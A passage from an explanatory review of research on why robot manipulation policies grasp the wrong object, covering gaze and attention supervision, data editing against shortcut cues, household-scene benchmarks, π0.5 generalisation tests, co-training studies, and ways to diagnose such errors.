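*GABRIL* gets that information from an eye tracker mounted below the demonstrator's screen. For each frame, it builds a gaze mask with a bright spot where the person was looking, plus fainter and wider spots for the frames before and after. (Later frames are useful because people often look at something just before it becomes important.) The training loss is

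cloning loss + λ × (average squared difference between the network's activation map and the gaze mask),

where the activation map shows which parts of the image produce the strongest response in the encoder, and λ sets the weight of the gaze term. The policy does not need gaze data once training is over.

On 15 Atari games, the average improvements over cloning were:

| Method | Ordinary games | Previous action on the screen |
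|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Both together | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Gaze helped most in games with a misleading cue, where adding OREO brought little further improvement. Results varied by game, and in RoadRunner with the previous action shown on the screen, gaze combined with OREO scored 8,160 points, while plain cloning scored 9,177. In the CARLA driving simulator, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% in new weather and lighting.

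The Atari recordings took 1,160 minutes of play, but results were still reasonable in the two games where the researchers tried using gaze data for only a fifth of the recordings. None of the tests involved a robot arm. A person playing a game has little to look at besides the screen, while someone steering an arm may also look at the gripper, the controls or an obstacle. *GABRIL* acknowledges that gaze recordings may be noisy in such settings.

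Gaze also shows where to look but not what to look for, so the mask over a traffic light is the same whether the light is red or green. *GABRIL* proves that a policy will ignore misleading cues if its features can be worked out from the gaze mask alone, but such a policy could not tell red from green. The method therefore uses gaze only to supplement the cloning loss. It is not designed to stop a policy from copying its previous action.

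### Guiding attention inside a VLA

*GuidedVLA* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar supervision to π0. Each attention layer in the part that produces actions has several *heads*, which gather information separately. GuidedVLA adds a branch of heads with assigned jobs. A loss of −log(share of attention inside the object's outline) trains the object heads to attend to the object to be grasped or its destination. A share of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 84% gives 0.17. Skill heads learn to identify the current stage, such as picking or placing, and depth heads can read only the output of a separate depth-estimation network. The new branch initially has no influence on the action, so training begins with π0's existing abilities intact.

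Qwen3-VL proposes the object and skill labels, a tracking program extends the outlines through each video, and a person checks the result. Labelling 50 recordings takes about four minutes this way, compared with 43.5 by hand. The gains on LIBERO-Plus were uneven:

| Policy | Changed layout | Changed wording | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 69.6% | 63.1% | 68.2% |
| With object heads | 77.4% | 63.5% | 73.4% |
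| With skill heads | 76.3% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| With depth heads | 72.8% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| With all three | 79.9% | 62.6% | 75.4% |

The lack of improvement on changed wording suggests the object labels did not teach the policy to use the instruction better. In most LIBERO suites, an object head could match every label by learning to find the scene's usual target, without using the instruction, just as CIVIL's second encoder could find the cup by using the bowl as a cue.

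Jia and colleagues also ran six tasks on two real two-armed robots, with 20 trials per task. GuidedVLA raised the success rate from 55.8% to 75.8% without distracting objects and from 44.2% to 67.5% with them, so most of the benefit was probably not specific to distractors.

### Editing the data to break the shortcut

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) makes the wrong feature less useful instead of labelling the right one. The paper starts from a problem with wrist cameras. As the demonstrator reaches for an object, the object fills the camera's view, so a policy can learn to take whatever is most prominent there.

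Suppose demonstrators take each of two objects equally often, so the instruction carries 1 bit of information about which to take. If the requested object is always the more prominent one, the wrist view supplies the same bit and the instruction adds no information. If the images are edited so that a decoy is more prominent than the requested object in half of them, prominence no longer predicts the target, and the policy needs the instruction to identify it.

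PerturBot makes three changes to the training data for π0.5:

- It inserts decoys into the wrist images, away from the path of the grasp, so the recorded movement is still correct.
- A vision-language model writes detailed captions that specify the object, its position and the action.
- Recordings of random movements and failed attempts join the data, with new labels for what the robot actually did in each segment.

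The third change targets a different error, in which the policy lifts the gripper after closing it on nothing. π0 made a similar error in Li and colleagues' experiment when it continued to the box without holding the cup.

Liu and colleagues tested the policies on a real two-armed robot. In each of 50 cases, the robot had to put a named object in a named container, with six objects and three containers on the table. With ordinary fine-tuning, it succeeded in 42% of cases, and doubling the demonstrations raised this only to 48%. The success rate was 52% with the decoys alone, 54% with the captions alone and 56% with the extra recordings alone. With 50 cases each, gains of that size could be due to chance, but with all three changes together, the robot succeeded in 84% of cases. The rate of lifting an empty gripper fell from 82% to 24%.

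The decoys never stand in the path of the grasp, so the object straight ahead of the gripper is still always the target, and a policy could rely on that cue. The distraction test also used an object outside the path, so it was fairly similar to the training. A distractor directly in front of the gripper would be a harder test.

### When ignoring a cue removes useful information

All these methods rely on a judgement about which features matter in recorded scenes, and that judgement can be wrong for a new scene. For example, a teacher who demonstrates picking up a cup from a clear table may mark only the cup. If the policy learns to ignore everything unmarked, it may knock over a jug that later stands between the arm and the cup.

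A task can become impossible to learn if the teacher forgets to mention a feature. In one of Dai and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot has to open a drawer if a bulb is on and move a sliding door if the bulb is off. If the teacher never mentioned the bulb, masking would remove it from the images, and the policy could only guess which action to take. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that teachers may forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one, and suggest that the robot could prompt them during the demonstrations.

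PerturBot's control experiments measure the cost of discarding a useful input. The middle column comes from 50 separate trials with a distractor near the wrist camera:

| Training of π0.5 | Took the distractor | Completed the 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68% | 42% |
| Wrist camera removed | 12% | 26% |
| Decoys placed anywhere in the wrist view | 50% | 40% |
| Decoys kept off the path of the grasp | 36% | 52% |
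| All three PerturBot changes | 20% | 84% |

Removing the wrist camera was the most effective way to stop the robot from taking the distractor, but it also gave the worst success rate. Without the camera, the policy selected the requested object in only 48% of trials, compared with 88% for ordinary fine-tuning and 90% for PerturBot. The wrist view was misleading about which object to take but useful for reaching and grasping it. The third row shows that a careless edit can also do harm. If a decoy is added in the path of the grasp, the robot may need to move differently, which would make the recorded action incorrect.

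GuidedVLA's ablations support the same caution. When Jia and colleagues gradually replaced the depth information with noise, success under layout changes fell from 76.7% to 15.6%, while π0, which has no depth heads, scored 69.6%. A policy trained to rely on a signal can therefore do worse when that signal is corrupted than a policy that never had it. In another series, raising the share of attention on the marked objects from 25% to 100% increased success from 61.3% to 74.6%. But only 26.5% of π0's attention falls on those objects and it still scores 69.6%, so it must get much of the information it needs in some other way.

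A test that only counts responses to distractors would rank the policy without a wrist camera first. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a score, GroundFscore, that also checks whether a policy responds when it should. They edit an input in ways that should leave the action unchanged, and measure the unwanted change R as a share of the action's size. They then make edits that should change the action, such as naming another object, and measure the share S of the required change that the policy makes. The score is

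2 × S × (1 − R) ÷ (S + 1 − R).

A policy with R = 0.2 and S = 0.5 scores 0.62, while one that ignores its input has R = 0 and S = 0, and scores 0. On the visual edits, the policy without a wrist camera scored 0.16, below the 0.28 for ordinary fine-tuning. Across 36 trained policies, GroundFscore had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding shortcut errors on the robot, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary success rate.

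Computing the score requires no robot trials once the test set exists, but building that set requires pairs of expert recordings from the same starting state. Someone must also decide in advance which edits should change the action, so the test omits any cue that nobody has thought of.

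## Tests in household scenes and unfamiliar homes

Most tests of wrong-object grasps use one table and a few objects, often arranged to expose a particular cue. Homes contain far more objects, in arrangements nobody planned. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* comes closer to these conditions in simulation, with 1,009 indoor scenes, 413 objects, and random positions for the robot and its main camera. It tests five policies without training them on the benchmark: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, MolmoAct2 (a VLA that estimates depth before it acts) and DreamZero (which predicts video of the near future along with its actions). All five had learned from DROID, the real-robot dataset designed for variety.

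### How often the gripper touched the wrong object

In one task, the robot had to lift a particular object with others crowded around it. Over 1,000 scenes, success rates ranged from 2.8% for π0 to 18.0% for DreamZero, with π0.5 at 14.1%. Every policy succeeded less than half as often with five or more objects near the target as with none. The task was possible in every scene, because the researchers kept only those where a planning program with full knowledge of the scene could lift the target, though that program was allowed to knock over other objects.

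To find out why trials failed, the researchers labelled 611 of them by hand, about 200 each from π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2:

| Outcome | Trials | Share of all trials | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched nothing that it could have grasped | 177 | 29% | 34% |
| Touched the wrong object | 157 | 26% | 30% |
| Went for the right object but failed to grasp it | 159 | 26% | 31% |
| Went for the right object but hit clutter | 26 | 4% | 5% |
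| Lifted the right object | 92 | 15% | |

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* calls wrong-object selection the dominant failure, but in the pooled counts, failing to touch anything was more common, and failed grasps were about as common as wrong-object errors. The claim fits crowded scenes better, because wrong-object errors accounted for almost all of the drop in success when more than one object stood near the target.

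Part of that increase may come from the labelling rules. Under the researchers' instructions for automated labelling, a trial counts as a clutter failure only if the gripper also touches the target. If the gripper heads for the right cup, bumps into a jar and never reaches the cup, the trial counts as a wrong-object error. Such blocked reaches are more likely in a crowded scene, even if the policy chooses its target as well as in an uncluttered one.

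Choosing the right object more often would not alone have made these policies reliable. The robot went for the right object in 277 trials and lifted it in 92 of them, about a third. If it had chosen correctly in the 157 trials where it went for the wrong object, and lifted the right one at the same rate, it would have succeeded about 52 more times, raising the success rate from 15% to about 24%.

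The paper doesn't report how often two people agreed on a label. The researchers asked several vision-language models to label the same trials from still images, but the best matched the human labels only 52% of the time on average. Gemini 3.1 labelled 257 trials as wrong-object errors, but the researchers had given only 126 of those the same label. With Gemini's labels, the wrong-object rate would have been 42% instead of 26%.

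In 295 trials on real robots, five policies ranked in the same order as in simulation, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.79. This supports using the simulator to compare policies, but the share of wrong-object errors has not been confirmed on real robots because all the labelled trials came from simulation.

### Possible reasons for the errors

The benchmark measures how often policies touched the wrong object, but not why. The policies had never trained in these scenes, so they could not have memorised where each object stood. The researchers also did not move a suspected cue while keeping the target in place. A policy might have touched the wrong object because it didn't recognise the target, because another object stood out more, or because it reached inaccurately.

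The researchers suspect the shared training data, because different kinds of policy succeeded in the same scenes. If π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2 had succeeded independently, all three would have lifted the target in about five of the 1,000 scenes, but they did so in 38. However, some scenes are easier than others, for instance because the target is within easy reach, and this would produce the same pattern in policies with no training data in common.

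A count of the objects in DROID offers some support for the suspicion. In a random sample of 396 recordings, only about 17% had four or more objects close to the target, but 59% had at least two, so the policies were trained on some clutter. Training one of them on more crowded scenes would test the suspicion directly.

In another task, the robot had to pick up objects by a suitable part, such as a hot pan by its handle. In about half of the successful lifts, the robot gripped the wrong part. Changing the instruction from "pick up the pan" to "pick up the pan by the handle" made little difference.

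A task with two mugs separates choosing from grasping more clearly. The mugs drop onto a table, one covers a ball, and the robot has to lift that mug. A grasping program that picked a mug at random succeeded in 17.3% of trials. The same program succeeded in 28.2% when a vision-language model that remembered the ball's position chose the mug. A random pick is right half the time, so perfect choices would have doubled the random success rate to 34.6%. The model therefore probably chose correctly about four times in five, and most of the remaining failures came from the grasp.

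### π0.5 in homes absent from its training data

π0.5 did much better in real rooms. Black and colleagues tested it in three homes that were not in its training data, with ten trials of each task. The robot put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and it succeeded consistently in each home. These tasks are a weak test for wrong-object grasps, because a robot that has to clear away all the dishes can start with any of them.

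In a separate test in two unfamiliar kitchens, the robot faced five objects and had to move a target object, for example by putting the scissors into a drawer. The target was always further away than the other four, so a policy that took the nearest object would never be right. A policy that chose at random would be right 20% of the time. The "familiar" objects were new examples of kinds in the training data, such as tongs and bowls. The unfamiliar ones included a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles.

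The developer, Physical Intelligence, gives these results for the full model and for versions trained without some of the data:

| Training data | Familiar: chose the named object | Familiar: put it in the right place | Unfamiliar: chose the named object | Unfamiliar: put it in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
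| Without other robots' recordings from laboratories | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms' recordings from many environments | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The full model therefore failed to choose the named object in 14% of trials with familiar objects and 6% with unfamiliar ones. It nearly always finished the task once it had chosen correctly, so choosing was the main source of error in these tests. The two tests used different items, and only the familiar test included the sink, so the higher score for unfamiliar objects doesn't mean they are easier in general.

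In Physical Intelligence's tests with unfamiliar objects, removing the recordings of fixed arms in many environments cut the rate of correct choices from 94% to 33%, while removing the web data cut it to 80%. The company nonetheless describes web data as making the biggest difference for unfamiliar objects. Unlike removing the recordings, removing the web data affected choices only among unfamiliar objects.

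### More homes with the same amount of data

Removing part of the training data reduces both its variety and its size. To test variety alone, Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on mobile-robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, using the same number of distinct training examples for each version. Versions trained on more locations chose the named object more often, and this rate rose faster for familiar kinds of object than for unfamiliar ones.

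This is good evidence that variety helps, as the theory of diverse data predicts, but it does not show that shortcuts became weaker. Each new home also brings new household items, so the model may have improved because it learned to recognise and handle more things. Using the same objects in every home would separate these explanations. If the model's choices still improved with more homes, the wider range of rooms and layouts would be the likely reason.

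On the household tasks, the version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a version also trained on data from the test homes. Versions trained only on mobile-robot recordings, without the other robots' data or the web data, did significantly worse, even when those recordings came from the test homes.

The developer ran all these tests and chose the rooms and objects. It alternated between policies during testing so that changes in the surroundings were less likely to favour one of them. Independent tests of π0.5 have produced much lower scores, including the 14.1% in simulated clutter, but they used versions fine-tuned on other data. In the simulated scenes, objects were also packed around the target. A version fine-tuned on LIBERO often went to an object's training location after the object had moved, so the good results in homes may not hold after further training on a narrow dataset.

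According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, Physical Intelligence designed the later π0.7 to recombine skills from its training, and the company's researchers report early signs that it can. To test whether this ability extends to choosing the right target, researchers could place familiar objects where only other objects appeared during training.

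### Which extra data helps with instructions

In a larger comparison of training data, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), Lin, Arora and colleagues from the Toyota Research Institute and Tsinghua University trained 89 policies. The baseline learned only from 523 hours of recordings from the institute's own type of robot. Other policies also learned from one or more extra sources, which is called *co-training*.

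To test instruction following, the researchers set out 15 arrangements of six to eight objects in front of a real two-armed robot. They gave three different instructions for each arrangement, so a policy that always made the same movement in a given scene could not satisfy all three. Some instructions named familiar objects, some reworded the request (such as "writing tools" for pens), and some named objects absent from the robot's own training data.

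| Extra training data | Effect on instruction following |
|---|---|
| Image-and-text data about finding objects and judging their positions | Large improvement, especially with unfamiliar objects |
| Detailed descriptions of the robot's recordings | Improvement, larger when a language model wrote them |
| Descriptions of videos of people handling objects | Large improvement, especially with unfamiliar objects |
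| Recordings from other types of robot | Improvement |

The descriptions of robot recordings, known as *dense language annotation*, were of two kinds. A simple program compared the hand's position with its position 16 steps later and wrote out the change, for example that the right gripper moves forward and closes. GPT-5 wrote fuller descriptions that also mentioned the objects. Both kinds helped most when the policy learned from them first and then trained on the robot's actions alone. Lin and colleagues think the descriptions teach the policy how words relate to movements. They cannot introduce new objects, which may explain why ordinary image-and-text data and descriptions of human videos helped more with unfamiliar objects.

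Combining all the useful sources gave an average score of 69.4%, which Lin and colleagues describe as a 45.3% improvement. That would put the baseline at about 48% if the improvement is relative, or about 24% if it is in percentage points.

The score measures progress through four stages: coming within 10 cm of the target, grasping it, carrying it to within 10 cm of the destination, and placing it correctly. A robot that comes close to the scissors and then grasps the tongs beside them would earn a quarter of the points. The study therefore shows which data improved performance after an instruction, but not how much wrong-object grasps fell. The scoring seems reliable, because separate reviewers checked 895 trials without knowing which policy they were watching, and their scores differed from the originals by 2% on average.

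Lin and colleagues argue that these data help by preserving the vision-language model's understanding of images and words. On a test of questions about pictures, the model scored 32 before robot training, almost zero after training on robot actions alone, and 58 when image-and-text data were added. But the policy that had learned from GPT-5's descriptions followed instructions better than the baseline even though it also scored almost zero. A policy can apparently lose the ability to answer questions and still keep something useful for choosing objects.

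The two groups reach different conclusions about also training a policy to predict actions as discrete symbols. Black and colleagues credit this with much of π0.5's advantage over π0 in following instructions. In simulation, Lin and colleagues found no significant benefit and, with the type of symbol that π0.5 uses, worse performance on new tasks. They therefore left the symbols out of their instruction tests on the real robot, so the two results are not directly comparable. The amount of data might also matter, because in the Toyota simulations the symbols worked significantly better when recordings from other robots were included, though still no better than training without the symbols.

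### Finding the cause of an error in daily use

None of these studies measures how often household robots take the wrong item in daily use. To calculate this rate, a company would need to log, for every request, the object the person asked for and the object the robot took. Complaints alone would miss errors that nobody noticed and would not show how many requests went well. Labelling the log automatically is also risky, because the vision-language models often mislabelled the simulated trials.

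A rate would still not reveal the cause. If someone asks for a blue mug and the robot takes a white one beside the kettle, the log should contain the instruction as the robot received it, because a speech-recognition error would produce the same mistake. The log should also include any intermediate step. Given a broad command such as "clean the bedroom", π0.5 first generates a narrower instruction, such as "pick up pillow". If that instruction names the wrong object, the error happened before the arm moved.

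If the instruction was correct, the next step is to set up the scene again and change one thing at a time, still asking for the blue mug. Two changes would separate three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Object taken after swapping the mugs | Object taken after moving the kettle next to a sugar jar |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reaches for a remembered spot | Blue mug | White mug |
| The robot reaches for whatever is beside the kettle | Blue mug | Sugar jar |
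| The robot prefers the white mug | White mug | White mug |

Each test needs several repetitions, because a policy that starts from random numbers can act differently in the same scene. Engineers could also edit the recorded images and run the policy on them. This would predict only the next few movements, because a different movement would change what the cameras record afterwards.

These tests would identify the cue, but engineers would have to search the training data to find out why the policy relies on it. If the demonstrators nearly always took the mug beside the kettle, the policy likely learned a spurious cue from them. If the mugs stood all over the kitchen in the demonstrations, the preference must have come from something else, perhaps the model's earlier training.
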